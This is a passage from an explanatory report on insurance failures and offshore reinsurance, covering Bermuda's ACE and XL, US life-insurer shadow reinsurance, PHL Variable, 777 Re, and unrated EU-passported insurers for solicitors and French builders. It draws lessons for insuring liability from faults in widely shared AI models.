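Insurers often respond by paying the agency less commission and giving it a share of the profits. Suppose the agency in the earlier example now earns 10% of premium plus half of any profit left after claims and expenses. In the last row, half of expected claims come from a rare fault in an AI model that many customers share, and the agency's earnings are for a year in which that fault does not occur.

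| How the carrier pays the agency | At a price of $10,000 | At a price of $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of premium | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 10% of premium and half the profit | $1.75 million | $1.4 million |
| The same, in a year without the shared fault | $3.38 million | $3.45 million |

With ordinary claims, the agency now loses money by cutting its price. But if the basic commission were 15% instead of 10%, it would earn more at the low price ($2.1 million) than at the fair one ($2 million). The last row is more worrying for AI insurance. In most years the rare fault does not happen, so the policies look very profitable and the agency again earns slightly more by selling twice as many of them too cheaply.

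Holding back the profit share for five years, as the model law sometimes requires, helps only a little. If the fault has a 1-in-60 chance of occurring each year, there is a 92% chance that it will not occur in a given five-year period. The agency would then collect its full share on policies that were badly underpriced. A carrier could make the agency bear some of the losses, but a small agency that owes $20 million after a disaster is judgment-proof.

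Audits can deal with this more directly. A carrier can limit the total cover that an agency sells to customers who depend on any one model, and an auditor can check the agency's records against that limit without judging whether each price is right. The agency must record which model every customer uses and update the record when the customer switches. Transit could not have passed such an audit, because it did not know how many policies it had issued.

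## Bermuda: liability insurers of the 1980s and life reinsurers today

When Transit became insolvent in December 1985, many large American companies could not buy enough liability insurance at any price. Some of them had just founded their own insurer, ACE, headquartered in Bermuda, and another group founded XL the following year. Both grew into global insurers. This century, American life insurers have moved hundreds of billions of dollars of liabilities to reinsurers in Bermuda and other places with lighter rules, often to companies in their own group. Some of these deals hid how little money there was to pay policyholders. The insurer's location seems to have mattered less than who would lose money if it failed.

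### The liability shortage of 1984 to 1986

In the mid-1980s large companies found it especially hard to buy excess cover, which pays the part of a claim above an ordinary policy's limit. American industrial companies were virtually unable to get high-level insurance, according to Euromoney's *Bermuda*. Chubb's *Our History* reports that cover for directors and officers was also scarce.

Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine attributes the crisis largely to claims over asbestos and pollution. Liability policies had usually covered any injury that happened during the policy year, no matter how much later the victim sued. If a worker breathed asbestos in 1960 and fell ill in 1982, insurers could owe him money under policies they had priced two decades earlier. Insurers could not tell how many more such claims would come. They had also cut prices in the early 1980s, as Harrington and Danzon documented,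 and many had therefore set aside too little to pay claims.

Insurers raised prices, cut limits and narrowed their policies. In 1986 ISO, which wrote the generative AI exclusions forty years later, changed its standard general liability policy to exclude nearly all pollution claims. Insurers excluded pollution after it had caused them large losses, but they are excluding AI before courts have resolved many claims. Prices for AI cover may therefore be even less certain than those for excess liability cover were in 1985.

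### How ACE and XL worked

Bob Clements of the broker Marsh & McLennan raised the capital for ACE (American Casualty Excess) from 34 sponsors, including some of America's largest corporations. RG Magazines reports that ACE opened in August 1985 and that its sponsors were also its customers. It sold high-level cover for general liability, for directors and officers, and for managers of benefit plans. A year later, Marsh brought together 68 Fortune 500 companies to form XL, according to AXA XL's *From Crisis to Catalyst*.

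Both companies looked like examples of regulatory arbitrage. According to The Royal Gazette's *ACE*, the founders incorporated ACE in the Cayman Islands, and its first office in Bermuda had six full-time employees. According to The Royal Gazette's *XL*, that company's parent was also a Cayman company, and its insurer, which was in Barbados until 1990, had early premiums of more than $206 million. A regulator who knew only that a new company with six employees was selling very large policies from an island would have had good reason to worry.

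The two insurers developed a policy wording, the Bermuda Form, to address the problem of old claims. It generally covers an injury only if the customer reports it while the policy is in force, so the insurer does not have to wait decades to learn which policies will produce claims. Disputes go to arbitrators in London instead of to American juries.

The Bermuda Form also lets a customer combine injuries from the same cause into one event. Suppose a faulty product injures 10,000 people and each claim costs $30,000, for a total of $300 million. A policy that starts paying above $100 million, with a limit of $100 million, would pay nothing if the claims counted as separate events. If they count as one event, it pays the full $100 million, but only once, however many people are hurt.

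In AI liability, a clause like this would limit what the insurer can lose on one customer whose chatbot injures thousands of people. It would not help if 50 customers used the same faulty model, because the insurer would then owe 50 separate limits.

### Owners who were also customers

AXA XL says the founders aimed to create a "well capitalized" insurer. Most insurers would describe themselves that way, but the founders had good reason to want one that was. They had enough assets to pay whatever a court awarded, and would have had to do so themselves if their insurer didn't.

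Suppose 34 companies each put $10 million into an insurer that sells each of them a $100 million policy. Ignoring premiums, the insurer has $340 million. If five owners have full-limit claims in the same year, it owes $500 million and falls $32 million short on each claim. If every owner had put in $20 million, the insurer would have $680 million and could pay all five in full. Each owner would still hold the extra $10 million as an investment, so contributing it would cost much less than $10 million.

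A judgment-proof firm would have less reason to pay for the extra capital, because most of the benefit would go to the people it injured. The founders' wealth therefore mattered as much as their ownership of the insurer. A pool of 34 start-ups with $200,000 each could own their insurer and still prefer to put little capital into it.

Pooling also gave each founder access to other companies' money, which an AI developer's own captive would not provide without reinsurance. The founders came from a broad range of industries, so a single disaster was unlikely to hit all of them. They could see who else was joining, and had reason to object to a reckless applicant.

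The original arrangement did not last. XL sold 24.7 million shares to the public in 1991 at $25.50 each, for about $630 million. ACE also became a public company and later announced a $28.3 billion purchase of Chubb, as Business Insurance's *Ace, XL prepare to address challenges of growth* reports. It then took Chubb's name. AXA bought XL in 2018. By the time customers no longer controlled the two insurers, both had valuable reputations to protect, which also gave them reason to hold plenty of capital.

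Strong insurers that withdraw from a line of coverage can lose the business permanently. A broker quoted in Business Insurance's *Crisis boosts risk management practices, profile* says a lot of excess liability business left London for ACE and XL. Their successors, Chubb and AXA XL, are now in London's old position. Both are heavily exposed to AI through their ordinary policies, and AXA has filed many of the generative AI exclusions.

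ACE and XL are good evidence that an offshore start-up can be a sound response to an insurance shortage, but they are the success stories. In the same decade, Transit's agents were placing risk with many weak reinsurers.

### Shadow insurance

American life insurers began moving liabilities to affiliates on a large scale after reserve rules changed. In 2000 the NAIC adopted a rule that required much larger reserves for term life insurance, which pays only if the customer dies within a fixed period. A similar rule followed in 2003 for some other life policies. Ordinary company accounting required smaller reserves, closer to what the policies were likely to cost. In 2002 South Carolina passed a law that let life insurers set up captives that could hold these smaller reserves. Other states copied the law, partly to attract jobs and tax revenue.

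Koijen and Yogo (2013), in *Shadow Insurance*, measured the result using annual filings in which American life insurers list every reinsurance agreement. They defined a shadow reinsurer as one that belonged to the same group as the insurer, had no A.M. Best rating, and was not authorized in the insurer's home state, so it escaped that state's capital and reporting rules.

Liabilities passed to shadow reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Only 78 of the 521 companies in the 2012 data used shadow reinsurers, but those 78 had almost half the market. These companies passed on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from two cents a decade earlier.

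The destinations suggest that lighter rules or lower taxes were the main attraction. Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands took 9% of reinsurance between affiliates in 2002 and 46% in 2012. The share going to South Carolina and Vermont rose from almost nothing to 19%. If these places had offered better expertise, reinsurance with outside companies would probably have moved there in the same way, but it did not.

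Very little of the risk left the insurance groups. Metropolitan Life, the main insurer in the MetLife group, had passed $39.1 billion to reinsurers by 2012, nearly three times its capital. But the group as a whole had passed only $5.7 billion to outside reinsurers.

### How passing on a liability frees capital

In a simple example from Koijen and Yogo's (2016) *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"*, an insurer sells life policies for $100. State rules require a $110 reserve for these policies, but ordinary accounting requires only $90.

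| Step | Insurer | Captive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $10 of bonds and no liabilities, so $10 of capital | Empty |
| The insurer sells the policies | $110 of assets and a $110 reserve, so no capital | Empty |
| The insurer pays the captive $100 to take them over | $10 of bonds and no reserve, so $10 of capital | $90 of bonds in a trust, $10 of cash and a $90 reserve, so $10 of capital |

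The insurer can take credit for the reinsurance only if the captive posts collateral for the full $110. The captive has $90 of bonds, so it adds a bank's letter of credit for up to $20. The insurer gets its $10 of capital back and can use it to sell another $100 of policies. The captive can pay its $10 of cash to the parent company as a dividend.

Suppose the policies eventually cost $105. An insurer that had kept them would have $110 and could pay everyone. The insurer that passed them to a captive has $10 and the captive has $90, so the bank must supply the last $5. The bank will normally want the group to repay it. Policyholders are safe if the bank has to pay whether or not the group can repay, but New York's regulator found in 2013 that many captives relied on conditional letters of credit or only on the parent's guarantee. If no bank has to pay and the parent cannot, policyholders are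 $5 short.

If the insurer has used its $10 to sell a second batch of policies in the same way, the two batches cost $210 and the group has only $190 of bonds. The shortfall grows from $5 to $20 because the same $10 backs both batches.

### Cheaper policies and weaker insurers

Customers did benefit from lower prices. Koijen and Yogo estimate that without shadow insurance, the average company using it would have charged 10.4% more in 2012, and the industry would have sold about 7% less life insurance. They assume that shadow insurance lowered insurers' costs but did not directly affect customers' willingness to buy from them. This assumption is reasonable for 2012 because few customers had heard of shadow insurance.

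Koijen and Yogo also estimate that shadow insurance made the average company using it 3.5 times as likely to fail within ten years. They put the industry's expected loss at $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what state guaranty funds could pay. They had to assume that the captives had no capital under the rules for ordinary insurers, because almost all captives' accounts were confidential.

The few accounts Koijen and Yogo could see make that assumption plausible. Iowa published figures for eight captives, six of which had significantly negative capital under those rules. The eight had combined capital of negative $2.7 billion in 2014. Iowa's captives may not be typical, though, and the rules may have required more capital than the policies needed. Koijen and Yogo accept that they cannot tell how much of the missing capital, if any, was unnecessary.

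The two estimates also should not be weighed against each other as a benefit and a harm, because the price estimate assumes that ratings already reflected the risk of shadow insurance and the failure estimate assumes that they did not.

State regulators responded with Actuarial Guideline 48, which covers captives that life insurers use to avoid the larger reserves. *NAIC Adopts Actuarial Guideline Only for Life Insurer-Owned Captives* explains that if such a captive lacks enough approved security, the insurer's actuary must qualify the official opinion on the insurer's reserves.

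### PHL Variable

PHL Variable, a Connecticut life insurer, shows how an insurer can use a domestic captive to hide a shortfall. Its trouble began with large life policies it sold to elderly people between 2004 and 2007. Many of these policies ended up with investors. PHL had priced them badly, and low interest rates and poor investments made matters worse. Nassau, a company backed by the private equity firm Golden Gate Capital, bought PHL's parent and put in more than $200 million (Hilton 2026, *A decade in decline*). In late 2021 PHL moved to a different Golden Gate subsidiary, which separated it from Nassau's healthier insurers.

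PHL had passed liabilities to two Connecticut captives, Concord Re and Palisado Re. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of an NBC News investigation, a $450 million asset from a 2019 reinsurance deal turned out to be worthless. The asset was an affiliate's promise to pay claims above a set level, known as an excess-of-loss agreement. The NAIC's rules do not let insurers count such a promise as an asset, because they cannot sell it to pay claims, but Connecticut had given permission to count it.

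1. The captive obtains a promise that another company will pay if losses pass a very high level.
2. The state lets the captive record the promise as an asset, as if it held that much money.
3. The insurer passes liabilities to the captive, which now appears able to pay them, and reduces its own reserves.

In May 2024, PHL entered rehabilitation, a court process in which the state takes control of an insurer. Its capital was then about minus $900 million, and six months later it was minus $2.1 billion. The Capitol Forum's *Brookfield Wealth Solutions* (2024) attributes much of the change to Connecticut withdrawing PHL's special accounting permissions, though a bad loan to an affiliate and new tests of the reserves also contributed. Audited accounts reported in Mealey's *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026) show $6.05 billion of liabilities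 and a shortfall of $2.294 billion, which leaves about 62 cents in assets for every dollar owed.

Regulators had information about PHL's deals with its affiliates that the public did not. In *Conn. Insurance Dept. answers questions on PHL Variable's $2.2B plight* (Hilton 2026), the Connecticut Insurance Department said that it had approved the deals and that the filings were confidential. PHL's annual statements disclosed the deals, but nobody had to notify individual policyholders. The department's last completed examination covered the period through 2017. Golden Gate later refused to add capital and had no legal duty to do so.

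Bobby Samuelson, who edits a trade publication on life insurance, told Hilton that regulators could not reasonably have known that PHL had mispriced its policies, but he thought the accounting permissions had let the problem go largely unnoticed for years. That seems fair, since PHL might have had to stop much sooner without the captives, even though they did not cause the original losses. InsuranceNewsNet's *PHL Variable liquidation* reports that some policyholders go further and allege that Nassau drained PHL through circular deals in Connecticut, Vermont and the Cayman Islands. These policyholders hope to recover money from Nassau, and no court has ruled on their claims.

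According to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Variable Insurance Company Rehabilitation*, the state tried to sell the business but found that PHL had too few assets for a sale to leave policyholders better off than guaranty fund payments would. Connecticut's guaranty fund pays up to $500,000 in death benefits. One company that holds two policies worth $18 million has already paid more than $12 million in premiums. Hilton reports in *PHL Variable liquidation pushed out to 2027, Connecticut regulators say* (2026) that liquidation will not happen before 2027, more than two and a half years after the state took over.

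### 777 Re

The Miami investment firm 777 Partners created 777 Re, a Bermuda reinsurer that later failed. 777 Re announced its first deal, for $307 million of American annuities, in August 2019 (Intelligent Insurer, *New Bermuda reinsurer 777 Re sets up on island*). An annuity reinsurer receives money now and owes payments for many years, so its safety depends heavily on how it invests. 777 Re invested a lot in assets connected to its parent, whose interests included football clubs and budget airlines, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *BMA cracks down on life insurers' investments* (2024).

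The parent had also promised to supply capital if the reinsurer needed it. Suppose a reinsurer owes $1 billion, has invested $300 million in its parent's ventures, and counts on the parent for another $100 million. If the ventures fail, the parent is likely to run out of money at the same time, and the reinsurer can lose both its investment and the promised capital.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority changed 777 Re's board and appointed an investigator in November 2023, according to its *Notice 777 Re Ltd* (2024). It then restricted new business and ordered the company to reduce its investments in affiliates. The regulator found that 777 Re's parent had not provided the capital it owed under contract. 777 Re finished selling and restructuring assets by May 2024 and stopped doing insurance business, and the regulator cancelled its registration that September.

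Bermuda's regulator acted quickly once it intervened, compared with the years that PHL's policyholders have waited. But it had let the reinsurer grow for about four years while the reinsurer's investments and promised capital depended on the same owner. After the reinsurer closed, the American insurers that had sold the annuities still owed the payments, and some had problems of their own. The A-Cap group's insurers had invested heavily in 777 Partners' ventures, and The Royal Gazette reports that A-Cap and Utah's insurance department later went into mediation.

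### Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Vermont

A commercial reinsurer in Bermuda works under much stricter rules than a captive in Vermont, though people often speak of offshore insurance as if it had one set of rules.

| | Commercial life reinsurer in Bermuda | Reinsurer in the Cayman Islands | Life insurer's captive in Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Rules aligned with the European Union's | Rules not aligned with the European Union's | A legal minimum of $250,000, and letters of credit can count as assets |
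| Treatment by American regulators | Can qualify to post no collateral | Normally has to post full collateral | Normally has to post full collateral if the insurer's home state has not authorized it |
| Public accounts | Detailed disclosure of assets and liabilities since January 2026 | Limited | Usually confidential |

The European Union's Solvency II rules aim to make an insurer hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. The EU has treated Bermuda's rules for commercial insurers as equivalent since 2016, but that decision left out captives. If a shared AI model had a 1-in-60 chance of a fault each year, a carrier insuring its users would have to hold capital for that fault under such a standard. But its supervisor would need to know how many of the carrier's customers used the model.

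American regulators list Bermuda as a reciprocal jurisdiction, so a Bermuda reinsurer can qualify to post no collateral. By August 2026 regulators had approved 110 reinsurers from all reciprocal jurisdictions, according to *NAIC Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). If one of the Bermuda reinsurers takes on AI liability, the American carrier may have no bank guarantee and depends on Bermuda's supervision. Collateral is not always better protection, because it can be fraudulent. The Vesttoo deals ran through a Bermuda company and used false letters of credit as collateral. A ruling published by the Government of Bermuda (2024) records the view that the fraud was likely the largest in the island's market.

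Bermuda holds more than 80% of the American life and annuity liabilities reinsured offshore, and Cayman holds about 10%, according to The Royal Gazette. Cayman has applied to American regulators for qualified status, a lower level of recognition that can reduce the collateral a reinsurer must post. Guernsey and South Korea have also applied. As of August, the regulators had not set a timetable.

The Vermont column shows that American states can be as lenient as offshore jurisdictions. The Capitol Forum found that two Vermont captives of the life insurer American Equity counted excess-of-loss agreements as assets, at values of $1.6 billion and $934 million. Without them, the captives' capital would have been about minus $1.5 billion and minus $915 million. The agreements were with Hannover Re and Canada Life Re, so they may be worth much more than PHL's agreement with an affiliate. But even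 a strong reinsurer pays only if losses reach the agreed level, and the captive has no money from the agreement to spend before then.

### Bermuda's reforms

Bermuda has tightened its rules since 777 Re's growth. Appleby's *The long game* (2026) lists new guidance in January 2023 on deals that transfer whole blocks of policies, revised capital rules in March 2024 and the disclosure rules of January 2026. The disclosure rules address Koijen and Yogo's main complaint, at least for Bermuda's commercial life insurers. They should make it easier to see from a reinsurer's accounts that it has put much of its money into its owner's businesses.

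The Bermuda Monetary Authority, which regulates the market, argues that it is sound. Its *Insights and Reflections on Asset Intensive Reinsurance in Bermuda* (2025) calls this kind of reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes over large investments along with the policies, an "indispensable tool" for life insurers. In April 2026 the regulator reported that, under a stress expected once in 200 years, insurers' median ratio of easily sold assets to cash needed was 471%, against a required minimum of 105% (Araullo 2026, *Bermuda life insurers' liquidity ratios soar past regulatory minimum*).

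A median is of little use for predicting the next failure, because 777 Re was not typical. A reinsurer with enough cash for a bad year can also still lack the assets to cover all its future payments. The market's premiums rose 17.8% in 2024 to $200.1 billion (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025). Regulators around the world are paying increasing attention to its private investments and its deals between affiliates, according to *BILTIR signals continued scrutiny of Bermuda life reinsurance asset strategies* (Bolivar, 2026).

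### Actuarial Guideline 55

American regulators have concentrated on the insurers that pass business to reinsurers, since those are the companies they supervise. The NAIC's *Actuarial Guideline LV* (2025), usually called AG 55, applies to life insurers that have passed large amounts of business to reinsurers, whether onshore captives or offshore companies, that do not file full reserve reports in the United States. The insurer must compare the reserve before the deal with the reserve afterward, leaving out any part backed by certain weak assets. It must then test whether the remaining amount would cover claims in moderately bad conditions.

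The weak assets include letters of credit, excess-of-loss agreements and guarantees from parents or affiliates. In Koijen and Yogo's example, a captive might report a $110 reserve backed by $90 of bonds and a $20 letter of credit. Under AG 55, only the $90 of bonds would count, and the insurer would have to show that this was enough. A promise like the one behind PHL's $450 million asset would not count either.

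The guideline does not require any particular action if the money is not enough. The insurer's actuary decides whether to recommend more reserves, and the state can require them. Fred Andersen, the Minnesota regulator who led the work, said regulators had no plan to coordinate action on bad results, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline*.

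About 80 insurers filed the first reports in the second quarter of 2026. Reserves for many annuities fell after the deals, though Andersen said regulators had reached "no firm conclusions" about whether the reserves were adequate (Hilton 2026, in *Regulators*). Other insurers had kept their reserves at the full American level. Andersen said that if no extra capital stood behind those reserves, the arrangement could still resemble an insurer with a risk-based capital ratio near zero, which would normally make regulators step in.

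Baysinger and colleagues report that, early on, the business sent to reinsurers without American authorization generally came from newer, fairly small annuity companies that offered customers aggressive rates. Those deals also tended to cut the required assets sharply. Low prices and heavy reinsurance also seem to have gone together among the liability insurers that Harrington and Danzon studied.

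In August 2026 a committee of state regulators asked for a new capital charge on life business reinsured outside reciprocal jurisdictions, to cover the cost of taking the policies back if the reinsurer fails. Regulators want the charge in place by the end of 2027. It would make reinsuring in Cayman more expensive for American life insurers than reinsuring in Bermuda. Neither the charge nor AG 55 would apply to liability insurance.

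### Which history fits AI liability

The largest companies that use AI resemble the founders of ACE and XL. They have assets to protect, they may soon struggle to buy high limits, and they could raise the capital for an insurer themselves. AI developers also have the money, but they are too few to form a well-diversified pool. A pool of banks, hospitals, retailers and manufacturers would look more like the original 68 members of XL.

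It would still risk many owners making claims at once over the same fault, a problem that XL's founders mostly avoided. Suppose 68 companies in different industries each buy a $100 million policy from their own insurer, and 27 of them rely on the same AI model. A serious fault in that model could cost the insurer $2.7 billion, even though the risk would look well spread across industries. The owners could at least require each other to disclose which models they use, and would have a strong reason to.

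Small firms that build products on another company's AI model are in a position more like that of life insurance customers. A start-up that buys a policy to satisfy a customer does not choose the reinsurer behind it and may never learn its name, just as PHL's policyholders had no say in its captives. The carrier or its parent chooses the reinsurer and may gain from using one that holds less capital. An injured person has even less influence than a life insurance customer, who could have looked up the insurer's rating before buying.

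Liability insurers can also hold smaller reserves in Bermuda. American rules generally require them to set aside the full amount they expect to pay, even if payment is years away. Bermuda lets commercial insurers subtract the interest they will earn in the meantime. At 4% a year, a $100 million claim due in five years requires about $82 million today, plus a margin for risk. Discounting is reasonable if the estimate of the claim is right. But the extra $18 million partly protects an American insurer if the estimate is too low, and AI claims are much harder to estimate than deaths.

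Bermuda's AI insurance market offers only a little evidence so far. Relm, which sells AI liability cover, is based there. Axis Capital, one of the insurers behind the agency Armilla, has its headquarters on the island but backs Armilla through Lloyd's. AI users did not found either company to insure themselves, so customers lack the control that ACE's sponsors had. A buyer would have to judge these companies as it would any other insurer, by their capital, their reinsurance and how many of their policies depend on the same AI model.

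## Compulsory liability cover for lawyers and builders in Europe

Solicitors in England and Wales must be insured against claims for their mistakes, and French builders against claims for serious defects in their work. The law did much less to make sure that the insurer could pay. European rules let both groups buy cover from an insurer in another country, whose finances their own regulators did not supervise. Between 2010 and 2018, at least nine insurers that sold this cover failed or had to stop selling it. Thousands of law firms had to replace their insurance, and some French homeowners found cracks in their walls after their insurer had failed.

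### How the EU passport works

An insurer licensed in one country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may sell in all the others, through a branch or directly from home. This right, called the passport, covered the United Kingdom and Gibraltar, a British territory, until the end of 2020. The insurer's home supervisor checks its solvency, and supervisors in the other countries where it sells, called host supervisors, have to rely on that check. The European Court of Auditors' *EIOPA made an important contribution to supervision and stability* (2018) reports that 750 insurers sold €59 billion of insurance in other countries in 2016 without a local subsidiary.

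The auditors found that this gave supervisors poor incentives. If a home supervisor neglects an insurer that sells only abroad, another country's residents suffer. Several supervisors ranked insurers by their importance to national financial stability, so insurers with mostly foreign customers got little attention. That gave insurers a reason to set up in those supervisors' countries and sell elsewhere.

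The auditors describe an unnamed insurer that was growing fast in several countries at unusually low prices. Supervisors in those countries complained to the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors. The supervisor in the insurer's home country had not treated it as a priority, but after EIOPA intervened, that supervisor found that the company was not viable and stopped it from taking new business.

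The commentator Lieve Lowet points out that few insurers using the passport have failed and that the EU's solvency rules were not designed to prevent every failure. But failures that are rare across Europe can still do a lot of damage if they are concentrated in one compulsory line of insurance.

### Solicitors and their unrated insurers

An insurer could sell compulsory cover to solicitors with only a licence from a country in the passport system and a signed agreement to offer standard minimum terms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) called these companies "qualifying insurers". The Law Society, which represents solicitors, warned in a message passed on by Manchester Law Society that many people wrongly believed the SRA had vetted these insurers. The SRA changed the term to "participating insurers" in October 2013.

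Some of the insurers had no financial strength rating, which is an agency's opinion of whether an insurer can pay its claims. According to Mondaq's *The position on unrated insurers in the solicitors PII market*, many of them appeared after the 2009 crash and sold affordable policies to small firms that established insurers would not cover. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Introduction of a minimum financial strength rating requirement for Participating Insurers* (2014) found that they charged firms with one to ten partners about 15% less than rated insurers did. It also lists the main failures:

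| Insurer | Licensed in | Law firms insured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Ireland | 2,900 in 2009/10, about 30% of all firms | Entered administration in April 2010 |
| Lemma | Gibraltar | 590 before the 2011/12 insurance year, then one | Became insolvent in September 2012 |
| Balva | Latvia | About 1,500 in 2012/13 | Latvia stopped its new UK business in March 2013; later wound up |

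When Balva entered the British market, it did not yet have the right to sell there, so an unrated Icelandic insurer issued its policies. After Latvia acted, a British intermediary arranged to replace Balva's policies with new ones from Berliner, an unrated German insurer. The German regulator then intervened and Berliner withdrew. Firms were left unsure who insured them and whether their policies were valid.

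These insurers had much in common with Transit, the American carrier that lost track of its agents in the 1980s. The SRA listed their problems as rapid growth, little experience of the business, heavy reliance on reinsurance, and underwriting delegated through long chains of agents, though not every insurer had all of them. It also acknowledged that other unrated insurers had operated effectively. Rated and unrated insurers had left the market at about the same rate over five years, but both insolvencies and both regulatory interventions involved unrated insurers.

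### Who paid when the solicitors' insurers failed

Ireland's compensation fund eventually gave Quinn's customers some protection. Gibraltar had no such fund, so claims on Lemma's policies went to Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which charges the cost to other financial firms. Lemma's liquidator also obtained a disclaimer that effectively blocked further claims on Lemma's policies. The disclaimer especially hurt clients of closed law firms, because solicitors' insurance is supposed to cover claims for six years after a firm closes.

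When an insurer failed, the British scheme generally accepted claims only if the insured law firm's turnover was below £1 million. Clients of larger firms generally depended on what the firm and its partners could pay, plus whatever the insurer's liquidator distributed. The scheme could therefore protect a bank that had used a small firm but not an individual who had used a medium-sized one. The Solicitors Regulation Authority knew of large claims that neither insurance nor any compensation scheme had covered, but it could not estimate the total because many claims had yet to arrive.

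Partners in a law firm can be personally liable for its debts, so they had more reason than a judgment-proof start-up to care about their insurer's strength. Many chose an unrated insurer anyway. Solicitors Journal's *The unrated dilemma* reports that the share of firms using one rose from 9% to 16% in a year, and describes these insurers as a lifesaver for practices that could not afford the alternative. The compensation scheme may also have made small firms less careful, an effect Harrington attributed to guaranty funds. The SRA suggested that many lawyers simply do not know much about insurance.

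### The rating requirement that the SRA dropped

In early 2014 the SRA proposed that every insurer in the market should have a rating in the "B" range that the rating agency considered secure, such as B+ from AM Best. It estimated that a rating would cost about £40,000 to obtain and a similar amount each year to keep, or about 1% of premiums for the larger unrated insurers. Even if insurers raised prices by 5%, a small law firm's clients would pay only about 0.25% more.

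The SRA considered other safeguards too. It rejected letters of credit partly because nobody could say how large they should be. It rejected a fixed capital minimum because an insurer with enough capital for £1 million of premiums might sell £10 million the next year. Requiring an "A" rating would have kept out nearly all new insurers.

The SRA abandoned the proposal that May. It explained in *Professional Indemnity Insurance* (2014) that higher costs for small firms could outweigh the benefits, and that a rating does not guarantee solvency. Two of the insurers had said they might not get a rating by the October deadline, which could have left more than 2,000 firms without cover, according to Insurance Times' *Regulator says Solvency II will offer protections*. An SRA spokesman told the magazine that Solvency II, the EU's new capital rules, would provide the same protection as ratings.

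Three unrated insurers covered 2,560 law firms in 2013/14, about a quarter of the total: Alpha with 1,380, Elite with 1,046 and Enterprise with 134. Solvency II took effect in January 2016, and by mid-2018 all three had stopped selling insurance. Capital rules depend on an insurer's estimate of what it owes. If an insurer expects €50 million of claims but will have to pay €150 million, it can report plenty of capital when it has none.

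The SRA also planned to make law firms list their insurers' ratings, according to Insurance Insider's *SRA responds to unrated insurance concerns*. The ratings might help a client that hires solicitors often, such as a bank, but first-time home buyers would probably not know how to use them and could not choose the firm's insurer anyway.

### Ten-year insurance for French builders

Alpha and Elite also sold building insurance in France, where the law requires one policy for the owner and another for the builder. Both cover serious defects that appear within ten years of completion, such as cracks caused by faulty blocks. The owner's insurer pays for repairs as soon as it accepts a claim, without waiting to learn who was at fault, and then tries to recover the money from the builder's liability insurer.

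The insurer collects its premium at the start and pays most claims many years later. EIOPA's *Opinion on non-life cross border insurance business of a long-term nature* (2018) gives the typical pattern for builders' liability policies:

| Years after work begins | Share of claims that have appeared | Share of claim costs paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 57.7% |
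| 12 | 94.5% | 72.0% |

Suppose an insurer sells one year of policies that will cost €100 million in claims, but has only €70 million left from the premiums after expenses. After two years it has paid €4 million and still has €66 million. Ignoring investment income, it will run out of money in the twelfth year. If it keeps selling underpriced policies, the new premiums will postpone that further.

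An insurer's accounts will show the problem earlier only if it estimates future claims properly, which is especially hard for a newcomer. EIOPA reports that for an insurer that entered the market three years ago, about 95% of the money it should set aside for claims is for defects that nobody can see yet, compared with about 50% for an established insurer.

EIOPA also gives a rough method for estimating the reserve. After five years, an insurer has typically paid 19.5% of the eventual total, so one that has paid €10 million should expect to pay another €41 million. If its actuary wrongly assumes that it has paid 40%, it will reserve only €15 million. EIOPA warned that this kind of business could attract insurers without the necessary knowledge and lead to underpricing.

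### CBL and the insurers that relied on it

Five insurers that sold French building cover under the passport got into trouble within about two years:

| Insurer | Licensed in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gable | Liechtenstein | Barred from selling policies from September 2016 |
| Elite | Gibraltar | Stopped selling in July 2017 |
| CBL Insurance Europe | Ireland | Ordered to stop new business in February 2018 |
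| Alpha | Denmark | Declared bankrupt in May 2018 |
| Qudos | Denmark | In liquidation by December 2018 |

Low prices had attracted many customers in the building trade, according to the broker Verspieren's *Défaillance des assureurs construction en LPS*. Three of the five insurers, Elite, Alpha and CBL Insurance Europe, had reinsurance links with the same New Zealand company, CBL Insurance Ltd, though to a French builder the five might have looked like separate companies in four places.

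CBL began as an insurer of builders' warranties in New Zealand. By 2013 its premiums were NZ$165 million, with less than NZ$2 million coming from New Zealand, and by 2017 they had reached NZ$313 million. Trowbridge and Scholtens (2019), in *Independent Review of the Supervision of CBL Insurance Ltd by the RBNZ*, attribute the growth mainly to CBL's purchases of managing general agents in Europe. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank, commissioned this review of its own supervision of CBL.

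CBL reinsured about 80% of Elite's French business. When Gibraltar's regulator had the accountants PwC examine Elite in 2017, they estimated that its reserves were €147 million too low before reinsurance but only €27 million too low after it. Most of the shortfall had therefore passed to Elite's reinsurer, which had also set aside too little. In March 2018 the actuarial firm Finity compared CBL's reserves for its French business with estimates by Milliman, another actuarial firm:

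| Date | CBL's reserves | Milliman's estimate | Claims as a share of premiums, CBL | Claims as a share of premiums, Milliman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NZ$100 million | NZ$356 million | 25% | 70% |
| June 2017 | NZ$122 million | NZ$411 million | 27% | 71% |
| December 2017 | NZ$244 million | NZ$430 million | 45% | 71% |

Actuaries often disagree by about 10% on this kind of business, but not by a factor of three. CBL's data did not properly distinguish one-year policies from ten-year ones, and its actuaries had misapplied the French claims pattern. CBL's 25% should have looked implausible beside EIOPA's data on the French market, where claims on builders' liability policies cost about 132% of premiums after commissions, before counting investment income. The two measures are not identical, and CBL also covered building owners, whose policies were cheaper to insure, but these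 differences cannot explain such a large gap.

Peter Harris, who ran CBL's parent company, rejects the official account. He argues that the review left disputed questions unanswered and did not explain why CBL had no time to work through an agreed solution (*Former CBL chief demands ‘proper’ inquiry into RBNZ*). However, CBL's own actuary more than doubled the reserves during 2017. Even if Milliman's final estimate were cut by 30%, CBL would have been about NZ$57 million short.

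### What the supervisors knew

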